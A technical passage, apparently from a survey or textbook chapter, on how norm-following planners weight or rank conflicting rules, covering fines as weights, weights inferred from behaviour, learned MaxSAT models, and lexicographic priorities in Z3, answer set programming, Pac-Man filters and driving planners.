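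In their example, a self-driving car gets 3 penalty points for entering a "Do not enter" road, failing to stop for pedestrians or crossing on a red light. Speeding adds 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. The penalty applies at every time step in which the car breaks a rule, so the total grows with the length of the violation.

An earlier system treated three routes as equally good because they had the same number of steps. With the penalties, and assuming that each violation lasts one step, they score as follows:

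| Route | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | drives on while pedestrians are crossing; may also cross on red | 3 or 6 |
| B | enters a closed road; drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| C | enters the closed road but keeps to the speed limit | 3 |

The penalties correctly separate C from B. But if the light is green, A and C tie, so endangering pedestrians counts the same as using a closed road. Tummala and Inclezan recognize this and add a refinement to prevent harm to people. They use the three-point scale only as an illustration and say experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set the real numbers.

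They also explain why they didn't write the rules as soft constraints. Their policy language lets one rule override another, which removes some conflicts before the planner counts any penalties. It also records which rule led to each penalty. A MaxSAT programmer can get a similar record by naming the violation variables, but has to encode the exceptions by hand.

### Rewards for keeping norms

In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (2011), Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an agent that starts with a ready-made plan and decides how to carry it out, for example where to build a camp. The agent gains utility for complying with some norms and loses utility for violating others. Every way of carrying out the same plan has the same base value, so the agent mostly weighs the norms against each other, not against the goal.

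They tested this on a simulated bomb-clearing robot. The robot gained 10 for exploding a dangerous bomb as required and 5 for picking up a less dangerous one. It lost 100 for setting off an explosion too close to itself and 1 for entering a square with a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surrounded the robot, a version that always obeyed the norms could not move. The version that could break them stepped onto one bomb's square and exploded the bomb on the opposite side from two squares away, for a net gain of 9.

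This was almost the only situation in which the two versions behaved differently, so the average improvement over randomly generated worlds was small. Both took about 13 seconds to choose an action, because the program evaluated every way of carrying out the plan.

Rewards for compliance and penalties for violation have different effects when the agent can decide whether a norm applies. Penalties give it a reason to avoid triggering norms, as with the shock detector, while rewards give it a reason to trigger norms it can easily keep. Suppose the agent gains a for keeping a norm and loses b for breaking it. If the norm applies whatever the agent does, this is equivalent to one soft clause of weight a + b. If the agent can decide whether the norm applies, the designer would need two soft clauses in MaxSAT, "the norm applies and the agent keeps it" with weight a and "the agent doesn't violate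 it" with weight b.

### Fines and prices

None of these planners uses the amounts of real fines. Whether a designer should use them depends partly on whether a fine is a price or a sanction. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which they face for doing something forbidden. According to the summary in Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a sanction makes a person's costs jump at the edge of the forbidden zone, but a price does not. Most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right rule may matter more than the exact penalty.

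A soft clause resembles a sanction because its cost jumps from 0 to the full weight when the agent breaks the norm. But the solver uses that weight as a price, so whether it complies depends on the exact penalty. A fine can work well on people because most of them would have obeyed the law anyway. The solver has no such tendency, so the same fine may be far too low as a weight.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found evidence that even people don't respond only to the amount of a fine. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by 16:00, but the contract mentioned no penalty for being late. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more, which they removed at the start of week 17. The other four centers never had a fine.

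| Average late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups about doubled after the fine began, and they didn't fall when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and that the fine led them to believe nothing worse would follow. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes another explanation, that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy.

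The fine was small, less than a babysitter's hourly pay, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect. A solver wouldn't respond as the parents did, because raising a norm's weight from 0 to 10 can never make it break that norm more often, and returning the weight to 0 would make it ignore the norm completely. The experiment matters because something other than money had kept many parents punctual, and a weight of 10, taken from the fine, would leave that out.

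### What the amount of a fine measures

Real fines are also a poor measure of how serious one violation is relative to another. Gneezy and Rustichini list several from Israel at the time: 75 shekels for illegal parking, 360 for not cleaning up after a dog, and 1,000 plus further penalties for driving through a red light. A solver that used only the amounts would choose a plan that runs one red light over a plan that leaves dog droppings three times, because 1,000 is less than 3 × 360 = 1,080.

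One reason for such amounts could be that some offenses are hard to detect. In a standard economic argument, if a violation does harm h and the authorities catch a share p of offenders, a fine of h/p makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Suppose two violations each do harm of 50, and the authorities catch half the offenders for the first and a tenth for the second. The fines would then be 100 and 500, and a solver that used them as weights would treat the second violation as five times as serious as the first.

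Multiplying each fine by the chance of detection would recover the original harm only if the programmer used the lawmaker's estimate of that chance. If the programmer used the agent's own chance of getting caught, an agent good at hiding its violations would have lower weights and break more norms.

Some countries set fines according to income, so the same violation would have a different weight for a rich owner's car than for a poor owner's. The most serious offenses often lead to prison, which has no obvious value in money, and many duties have no legal penalty at all. For example, a privacy law might set a fine for sending the patient's record unredacted, while no comparable penalty exists for a missing signature.

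Legal penalties have advantages over weights that a developer or a language model makes up. They are public, so an outsider can check that the number in the program matches the one in the law. People can challenge them in court or press a legislature to change them. A company that profits when its agent breaks a rule doesn't decide how much the violation counts.

Weights taken from penalties are probably most suitable for minor rules where society is content to let people pay and carry on. Living Economics notes that prices are especially efficient when the cost of complying varies a lot from person to person. Penalties also suit Tummala and Inclezan's second proposed use, simulating how people respond to a policy. If some drivers treat fines as prices, a planner that minimizes fines can help a regulator predict which rules those drivers would break.

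But a public schedule of fines sets only the weights for violations, so whether an agent complies also depends on the value its operator puts on its goals. To use a parking fine of 75 shekels as a weight, a delivery company has to put a value in shekels on delivering a parcel on time. If it chooses 50, the van looks for a legal space, and if it chooses 100, the van parks illegally.

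## Weights inferred from behaviour: a cleaning robot

A schedule of fines lists what a lawmaker decided to charge for a violation. People's own choices are another possible source of weights. If a clerk regularly sends records late because she redacts them first, she presumably cares more about redaction than about the deadline. A program given enough such choices might be able to estimate how much more.

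Researchers had long used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour. In 2018, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz applied the idea to the weights of explicitly written norms. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018) describes a planner whose weights the designer sets, and a companion paper infers the weights from behaviour. Neither paper uses MaxSAT. The planner works on a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities.

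### A robot with four norms

The planner's main example is a simulated vacuum robot that cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them and makes messes. The robot can recharge its battery by docking, but it can't repair damage to itself. It has four norms, with weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose:

| Norm | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | duty | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | safety norm | 200 |
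| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | moral norm | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | social norm | 5 |

The norms are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to true/false logic. The duty, for example, reads "always, the rooms are clean".

To measure how badly a course of events breaks a norm, Kasenberg and Scheutz ask how many time steps someone would have to delete for the rest to satisfy it. Later steps count for less. If τ is the course of events, φ the norm and J a set of time steps, the violation cost is

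$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{J \,:\, \tau \setminus J \text{ satisfies } \varphi} \; \sum_{t \in J} \gamma^t ,$$

where γ, the discount factor, is 0.99 in the example. If the rooms are dirty only at steps 1 and 2, deleting those steps is enough, and the violation cost is 0.99 + 0.9801 = 1.9701. The total cost is the sum of each norm's violation cost multiplied by its weight.

At every step, the robot chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm for one step adds its discounted weight to a total penalty. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, where a policy specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. With four norms there are 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

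A MaxSAT programmer could make the penalty for violating an "always" norm grow with the violation's duration in the same way, by giving the violation variable for each step t a weight of w·γᵗ. The person's random movements are harder to encode, because if they were ordinary variables, the solver would set them to keep the person out of every dangerous room.

### What the robot did

Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the planner in four scenarios. In the simplest, the robot has only its cleaning duty, which it can't always fulfil because the person keeps making messes. It stops to recharge now and then, since an empty battery would prevent it from ever cleaning again.

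Next, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for vacuuming the puddle is at least 200. The robot therefore waits, and cleans any messes in the other room in the meantime.

In the third scenario, broken glass damages the robot if it is vacuumed and injures the person whenever they enter the room. The person changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 per step, so leaving the glass for even one step has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it is only 200, so the robot vacuums the glass despite the damage.

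Finally, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still talking when the robot arrives. The interruption has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total, 103.96, is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass.

This last choice depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With γ = 0.995, a case not in the paper, the penalty would be 200 for a permanently dirty room and 3.98 for the warning. The robot would then vacuum the glass, even though the weights are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. They mention the average penalty per step as an alternative, but a temporary violation would then have no effect.

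*Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) reports that the planner's results matched the researchers' intuitions in every simulated domain they tried. That is some evidence for the planner, but it can't show that 40,000 is the right weight for an injury. In the glass scenario, any weight above about 1,600 would make a single step's delay outweigh the damage to the robot.

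### From behaviour back to weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, start with a list of norms and a record of someone's behaviour, and look for the weights that best explain it. Their program works as follows:

1. For each situation in the record, it lists the actions that the demonstrator took at least once. It treats all of them as equally acceptable.
2. It takes a trial set of weights and calculates the expected cost of each possible action.
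3. It turns the costs into probabilities, with cheaper actions more likely.
4. It measures the gap between these probabilities and the recorded behaviour, using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, keeps them nonnegative with a sum of 1, and returns to step 2 until the values settle.

The probability of action a in situation s is

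$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C(s,a')}} ,$$

where C(s, a) is the expected total cost under the trial weights. The larger β is, the more strongly the formula favours the cheapest action. Kasenberg and Scheutz set it to 150.

They tested the method on a three-by-three grid, not on the vacuum robot. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. One norm requires it always to be in the "good" cell in the top-left corner, and another forbids it from ever being in the "bad" cell directly between the two corners. Moves succeed 80% of the time, so even a route around the bad cell carries some risk of entering it. As the bad cell's weight rises relative to the good cell's, the agent takes a wider detour and eventually ignores the good cell.

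Kasenberg and Scheutz generated the demonstrations with their planner, using ten runs of ten steps for each of four sets of weights. They also gave the program two decoy norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell", which played no part in the demonstrations.

| Demonstrated behaviour | True weights (good, bad) | Recovered weights (good, bad) | Recovered decoy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
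| Straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights led to exactly the demonstrator's policy, even in cells the demonstrator had never visited. But the weights were sometimes far from the true ones. In the first row, the two norms had equal weights, but the program made one twice as heavy as the other. The demonstrator's behaviour could not determine the ratio more precisely, because the agent takes the straight route whenever the bad cell's weight is less than about 1.82 times the good cell's.

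The fourth row is more worrying. The demonstrator cared about reaching the good cell but cared much more about avoiding the bad one. The program gave the true norm a weight of 0 and its opposite a weight of 0.066, as if the demonstrator wanted to stay out of the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused this. Whatever the cause, a norm that someone always sacrifices can look like one they don't hold, and an agent that learned from them might break that norm even when it conflicts with no other norm.

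### What a choice reveals

The same limits apply to weights for MaxSAT, and the patient's record shows why. Suppose a clerk sends the record unredacted in order to meet the deadline and get the doctor's signature. If she is minimizing the total weight of the norms she breaks, her choice reveals only that

$$w(\text{redact}) \le w(\text{deadline}) + w(\text{sign-off}) .$$

It doesn't show that redaction matters less to her than the deadline alone. On another day, no doctor is available, so she will miss the signature whatever she does. She redacts the record and sends it late, which shows that w(redact) is at least w(deadline). On a third day, she has to choose between the deadline and the signature, and chooses the deadline.

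The weights 5, 4 and 3 fit all three choices. So do 10, 8 and 6, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which plan has the lowest total. Kasenberg and Scheutz can therefore scale their weights to add up to 1.

But 100, 99 and 2 also fit, and those weights have quite different proportions. They lead to the same choices as 5, 4 and 3 in every conflict where each of the three norms is at stake only once. The choices differ if the clerk could get three signatures by sending one record late, with a separate penalty for each missing signature. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, the penalty is 4 for the late record and 9 for the missing signatures, so she should send the record late. With 100, 99 and 2, the penalties are 99 and 6, so she should do without the signatures.

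Each further choice adds an inequality and may shrink the region of possible weights. But an observer needs to know which plans were available to write down the right inequality. If the redaction software was down on the first day, the clerk's choice is no evidence of how much redaction matters to her.

### Learning a MaxSAT problem from examples

In *Learning MAX-SAT from Contextual Examples for Combinatorial Optimisation*, Kumar, Kolb and colleagues (2022) use examples that each consist of a plan, the temporary restrictions under which someone made it, and a label. In a hospital's staff schedule, a restriction might be that one nurse is on leave. The label is positive if the plan was among the best available under the restrictions, and negative otherwise. A negative label can mean either that the plan broke a hard constraint or that it was merely worse than another plan, so the program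 has to learn the hard constraints, soft constraints and weights together.

The more successful of their two programs starts with a random MaxSAT problem and improves it step by step. It picks an example that the current version labels wrongly and evaluates small changes that might correct the label, such as making a soft clause hard, halving a weight or changing a clause. It keeps the change that labels the most examples correctly. It occasionally restarts from a new random problem in case it has got stuck.

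Kumar and colleagues tested the programs on randomly generated problems whose true constraints and weights they knew. With 100 sets of restrictions and four examples for each, the learned problems labelled plans with 85% accuracy. About 15% of the recommended plans broke a true hard constraint. The others fell short of the best achievable weight by less than 6% on average. The results were clearly worse on every measure when the program wasn't given the restrictions behind each example.

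The kind of negative example also made a large difference:

| Negative examples | Accuracy | Recommended plans that break a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| All break a hard constraint | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| All are allowed but not the best | 84.8% | 15.0% |
| Half of each | 85.0% | 15.6% |

This suggests that flagrant violations would be poor training examples for an agent with norms. The program learns more from acceptable plans that someone rejected for a better one, because those show how the person weighs one norm against another.

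Learning is slow because the program must solve a new MaxSAT problem for every set of restrictions each time it tests a change. Berden, Kumar and colleagues (2022) speed this up in *Learning MAX-SAT Models from Examples Using Genetic Algorithms and Knowledge Compilation* by converting each candidate problem into a decision diagram, which the program can reuse for all the restrictions. They also replace the small changes with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of different candidates.

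An error rate of 15% on hard constraints would be unacceptable for serious norms. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee on the quality of the learned plans fails if breaking a hard constraint is infinitely bad, as it may be when safety is at stake. A designer would probably do better to write the hard constraints by hand and learn only the weights.

### Asking people to choose

Informative conflicts can take a long time to occur, so a program can also ask people what they prefer. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes CLEO, which learns weights for MaxSMT. In one example, a customer is looking for a place to build a house and cares about safety, price, air quality and the distance to her parents. CLEO uses its current weights to find two good candidates and asks her which she prefers. It then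 adjusts the weights to fit all her answers so far and repeats with two new candidates. The method favours sets of weights that are mostly zero, on the assumption that only a few of the many possible considerations matter to any one person.

Campigotto and colleagues ask for comparisons because people usually can't state their preferences before they see what is possible. CLEO accepts inconsistent answers. If no weights fit all of them, it looks for weights that fit them approximately.

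Kasenberg and Scheutz make a similar proposal for norms, in which an agent would invent moral dilemmas and put them to people. The best questions are those for which the remaining candidate weights imply different answers. For the clerk, the answer to "one late record or three unsigned ones?" would rule out either the weights 5, 4 and 3 or the weights 100, 99 and 2, whereas another question about a single record might rule out neither.

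Questions about importance in general are less useful. The clerk can't give a definite answer to "How important is punctuality compared with privacy?" without knowing how late the record would be and what it would expose. Decision analysts deal with this by swing weighting. They fix the worst and best outcomes for each criterion, then ask the person to imagine every criterion at its worst and pick the one they would most like to move to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings relative to it.

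If the worst delay is one hour, the clerk might give 100 points to redacting the record, 40 to getting the signature and 30 to avoiding the delay. The solver redacts the record, because 100 is more than the other two weights combined. If the worst delay is a week, during which the patient can't start treatment, she might give 100 points to avoiding the delay, 50 to redaction and 20 to the signature. The solver then sends the record on time and unredacted. The weights differ because the possible losses differ, even though the clerk's views on privacy and punctuality are the same.

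A single soft constraint, "send by 18:00", can't reflect this difference, but the programmer can add others, such as "send today" and "send this week", each with a weight for the additional harm. The robot's norm against damage has the same problem. The puddle takes two of the robot's ten units of health per step, but the norm as written would give the same penalty of 200 to a mess that took all ten in one step. Weights learned from behaviour also depend on the outcomes in the data, so a weight learned from delays of an hour is a poor guide to delays of a week.

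### Demonstrators who get it wrong

The inverse method assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action. It treats every action in the record as equally acceptable, so a driver who stops at a red light 99 times and runs it once, in otherwise identical situations, would seem to find both equally good. Counting how often the driver takes each action would improve the method. A smaller β would also allow for some actions being mistakes. But β and the weights appear in the formula only as a product, so an observer can't tell from behaviour whether a person is careful and has small weights or is careless and has large ones.

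Random errors do moderate damage. When Kumar and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, accuracy fell from 85% to 77%, and the share of recommended plans that broke a hard constraint doubled to 32%. They leave systematic errors, such as those of people who consistently choose worse plans, to future work. Systematic errors probably matter more for norms, because if nearly every driver speeds, more data will only strengthen the inference that the speed limit hardly matters.

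Two recent papers address parts of this problem. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) learn unweighted temporal-logic formulas from records that may contain faulty or missing data. Their program considers slightly altered versions of each record and requires the formula to fit at least one of them. This helps when a sensor incorrectly records what someone did, but not when the person did the wrong thing.

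In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) allow for users who prefer unsafe plans. The designer writes a safety specification, and each plan gets a score that is positive if the plan satisfies it and negative if it doesn't. The program learns weights from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. These weights multiply parts of the score, but they are all positive, so they can't change its sign. Even if a user prefers an unsafe plan to a safe one, the program will still score the safe one higher. Hard constraints would provide the same protection in MaxSAT. Neither approach corrects a user's bad habits in choosing among the plans that the designer allows.

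People also break norms that they endorse. The clerk may skip the doctor's signature at the end of a long shift and think that she shouldn't have. A program that learns only from her behaviour will infer a low weight for the signature, and the assistant will then skip signatures too, even though it doesn't get tired. Asking her at a quieter moment would probably produce a higher weight, but she may overstate how much she would give up for a signature, because she gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. The designer could instead show her the cases where she skipped it and ask which of those choices the assistant should repeat. Her answers would be labelled examples like those Kumar and colleagues use, and they would record both what she did and her judgement of it.

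## Ranked levels in place of weights: Pac-Man and traffic rules

A designer who has no good way to set weights can rank the norms instead. Under a lexicographic order, the solver compares two plans on the highest-ranked norm first, and uses a lower-ranked norm only if the plans tie on every norm above it.

For the patient's record, suppose redaction ranks first, then the deadline, then the signature. Only one kind of plan redacts the record, so that kind wins, even though the record goes out late and unsigned. With the weights 5, 4 and 3, the deadline and the signature together outweighed redaction, but in a ranking, lower norms can't combine to outweigh a higher one.

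### Two ways to compute a ranking

A level can contain several norms. In an invented example, the assistant handles a batch of records under two redaction norms on the top level, three deadlines on the middle level and four signature requirements on the bottom level. Only four plans are possible.

| Plan | Unredacted | Late | Unsigned | Total with weights 20, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
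| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

One method solves one level at a time. The first run finds that the minimum number of unredacted records is 0. The program adds this as a hard constraint, which removes plan A. The second run finds that at least one record must be late, which removes B. The third run picks D over C because D misses fewer signatures.

The other method needs only one run, with weights that are far enough apart. If a signature norm has weight 1, violations in the bottom level can add up to at most 4, so a deadline norm gets weight 5. Violations in the two lower levels together can then add up to at most 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, so a redaction norm gets weight 20. The last column of the table shows that these weights put the plans in the right order.

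More generally, let Wⱼ be the total weight of the norms on level j, using whole numbers within each level. The program multiplies every weight on level k by

$$M_k = 1 + \sum_{j \text{ below } k} M_j W_j .$$

The extra 1 is enough because two plans that differ on level k differ there by at least one unit. With one norm per level, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the weights of 63 levels add up to the largest signed 64-bit integer. Solving one level at a time keeps the numbers small but requires a separate solver run for each level.

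In Z3, each level can be a group of soft constraints with its own identifier, since Z3 optimizes the groups in the order of their declaration. In the program for the patient's record, these lines replace the three weighted ones:

```python
opt.add_soft(r, weight=1, id='privacy')
opt.add_soft(t <= 18, weight=1, id='deadline')
opt.add_soft(s, weight=1, id='signature')
```

Z3 now redacts the record and sends it at 19:00 or later, unsigned. Raising the deadline's weight to 1,000 makes no difference, because weights only count within a group. But if someone moves the deadline's line to the top, Z3 sends the record by 18:00, signed and unredacted. A programmer tidying the file could therefore change the agent's priorities without noticing.

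### The fence that must be white

Answer set programming also has built-in levels. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter encode each norm as a weak constraint with a weight and a level. Their solver, DLV, minimizes the total weight of broken constraints on the highest level, then on the next one down.

All their programs share a core. It generates candidate answers that specify, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard rules exclude any answer in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, the agent omits an obligatory action, or the agent takes a forbidden one. On level 1, every obligation or prohibition in an answer adds a penalty of 1, so the program doesn't add duties that no norm requires. The norms themselves are on level 2 or higher, and each penalizes an answer that leaves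 out the duty it requires.

One of their test cases is a well-known puzzle about a cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. The norm about the color is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The paper's general patterns lead to two weak constraints:

```
:~ -F(fence), not sea.               [1:2]
:~ Do(fence), not sea, -O(white).    [1:2]
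```

Here F means "forbidden", O means "obligatory", and a minus sign means "not". In the brackets, the weight comes before the level. Away from the sea, the first constraint adds a penalty of 1 if the answer doesn't include a ban on the fence. The second adds a penalty of 1 if there is a fence and the answer doesn't include an obligation for it to be white.

Suppose an inland cottage already has a fence. The hard rules don't allow a forbidden fence to exist, so the program has to drop the prohibition, which adds a penalty of 1 at level 2. It then has two options.

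| Answer | Cost on level 2 | Cost on level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The fence must be white | 1 | 1 |
| There is no duty about the color | 2 | 0 |

The first answer ranks higher because level 2 takes priority. If the levels were merged, each answer would have a total penalty of 2, and the solver could leave the fence any color. Engesser and Ciabattoni are right that any positive weights suffice for a contrary-to-duty pair on its own, but here the penalty for stating a duty competes with the penalties for violating norms, so the levels are needed.

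This encoding removes the losing obligation from the answer when two obligations conflict, whereas both can stay in force in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic. In Plato's dilemma, for example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child suddenly needs help. The duty to help is on level 3 and the promise is on level 2, so the solver's only answer includes the duty to help but no duty to the friend. An agent that should apologize afterwards would have to find the broken promise in the list of violated weak constraints.

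Hatschka and colleagues also give a procedure for assigning levels. The designer states which norms outrank which others. The program puts the norms that outrank nothing on level 2 and sets them aside. It then repeats this step with the remaining norms for level 3, and so on. This can create priorities that nobody stated. If a designer says only that redaction outranks the deadline, redaction goes on level 3, while the deadline and the signature both go on level 2. Redaction then also outranks the signature, although the designer never compared them.

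### Pac-Man with dietary rules

Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and eats pellets while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points. A reinforcement learning agent had learned to play for points, and the answer set program filtered out moves that broke the norms.

The "vegan" rules forbid eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" rules forbid only the blue one. Pac-Man can't always comply, because two edible ghosts may corner him or one may run into him. Hatschka and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, which used a different logic. They ran each filter for 1,000 games.

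| Rules and filter | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, earlier filter | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan, weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian, earlier filter | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |

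The new filter was faster and let Pac-Man eat fewer forbidden ghosts. Under the vegan rules, the number fell from 43 to 31 in 1,000 games, which could be due to chance. Under the vegetarian rules, it fell from 10 to 1, but Pac-Man also won fewer games. Hatschka and colleagues think he won less often because their filter lets him lose when the alternative is eating a forbidden ghost, as one would expect when the norms come before the score.

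These comparisons say little about ranking, though, because neither set of rules puts one norm above another. A third set does:

- Don't eat the blue ghost (level 3).
- Don't eat the orange ghost, unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost (level 2).
- After eating a ghost, stop for one move (level 2).

The first norm can conflict with the third, since a blue ghost may run into Pac-Man while he stands still. With these norms, he ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game, so the blue ghost was better protected. He won 89.9% of his games. But Hatschka and colleagues didn't test the same norms without the ranking, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed.

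They also found that even simple norms can need many weak constraints. The program can't directly forbid eating a ghost, because eating isn't a move. It has to forbid each move that could bring a ghost within reach, for every relative position of Pac-Man and the ghost.

### Calculating weights from a ranking

The 2025 merchant study by Neufeld and colleagues takes a ranking of norms as input but still gives the agent numerical punishments. A program picks, from the policies that would be best under some set of punishments, the one with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, using the second norm to break ties, and so on. It then calculates the punishments with the smallest total that make this policy better than all the others.

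The widely spaced weights of 20, 5 and 1 enforce the ranking whatever plans are available. The merchant's punishments were fitted to a single map, so the top-ranked norm could get the smaller punishment. On another map, the same punishments might enforce the opposite ranking.

The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. A world with 5 actions and 20 states has up to 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion. However, the agent learns about each norm separately, so a designer can suspend a norm without retraining the agent.

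In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues returned to Pac-Man with neural networks, which made this calculation infeasible. They searched for good punishments by trial and error, testing 100 combinations for each set of norms. They also gave up the strict ranking, for reasons explained below.

### Driving past a broken-down car

Driving often forces a choice between rules of clearly different importance. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the lane. The paper also mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger.

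Their planner gives each rule, written as a formula in temporal logic, a reward and looks for the route with the highest total reward for the rules it satisfies. This is the same objective as in weighted MaxSAT. The planner doesn't use a strict ranking, and would follow one only if the designer spaced the rewards widely enough.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that ranks its rules. Signal temporal logic expresses timed rules about continuous quantities such as speed and distance. It also measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, so a car 2 meters outside its lane does worse than one 10 centimeters outside.

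With these measurements, no finite weight is always enough to give the higher rule priority, because differences on a continuous scale can be as small as you like. In one of Halder and colleagues' examples, one trajectory violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. The first trajectory ranks first because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller. If the lower rule has weight 1, the higher rule needs a weight above 98,000 to preserve that order, since 98,000 × 0.001 = 98. If the difference were a millionth, it would need a weight above 98 million.

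No other single score would work either. Suppose a score u put all pairs of violations (x, y) in lexicographic order, with lower scores for better pairs. For every x, the gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1) would contain at least one fraction. The gaps for different values of x couldn't overlap, because any pair with a smaller x has a lower score. Every real number x would therefore have a fraction of its own, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

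Ordinary MaxSAT avoids this problem because a soft clause is either kept or broken. The problem can return in MaxSMT if the designer minimizes a real-valued quantity, such as the length of a delay.

### Turning violations into whole numbers

Halder and colleagues solve the problem by dividing each rule's violations into bands. They point out that driving 0.5 km/h over a speed limit is practically the same as driving 1 km/h over, while 10 km/h over is much worse. Each band gets a whole number, with 0 for no violation, so widely spaced weights work again.

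In the main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and three rules apply, ranked in this order: don't collide, make progress, stay in the lane. Collision has one violation band, progress has six and the lane rule has three. The weights are powers of two, with 32 for collision, 4 for progress and 1 for the lane rule.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
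| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The formula for the batch of records would give 28, 4 and 1. Halder and colleagues round these up to powers of two so that each rule has its own block of binary digits. A total of 48 is 110000 in binary, which splits into 1, 100 and 00, or violation bands of 1, 4 and 0. A reader can therefore recover each rule's violation band from the total, which isn't generally possible with a weighted sum.

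The bands also change the ranking slightly. The third trajectory makes a little more progress than the first two, so it would win under the exact measurements. But all three are in the same progress band, so the lane rule decides between them. In 10,000 randomly generated test problems, more bands brought the results closer to the exact ranking.

### Twelve traffic rules

For realistic traffic, Halder and colleagues ranked twelve rules:

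| Rank | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stay within the car's own speed and steering limits |
| 2 | Don't collide |
| 3 | Pull aside and slow down for an ambulance |
| 4 | Keep a minimum distance from obstacles |
| 5 | Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with some leeway after it cuts in |
| 6 | Stay in the lane |
| 7 | Stay out of an intersection when another vehicle has priority |
| 8 and 9 | Keep to the speed limits |
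| 10 | Don't hold up traffic |
| 11 | Avoid harsh acceleration |
| 12 | Keep to the schedule |

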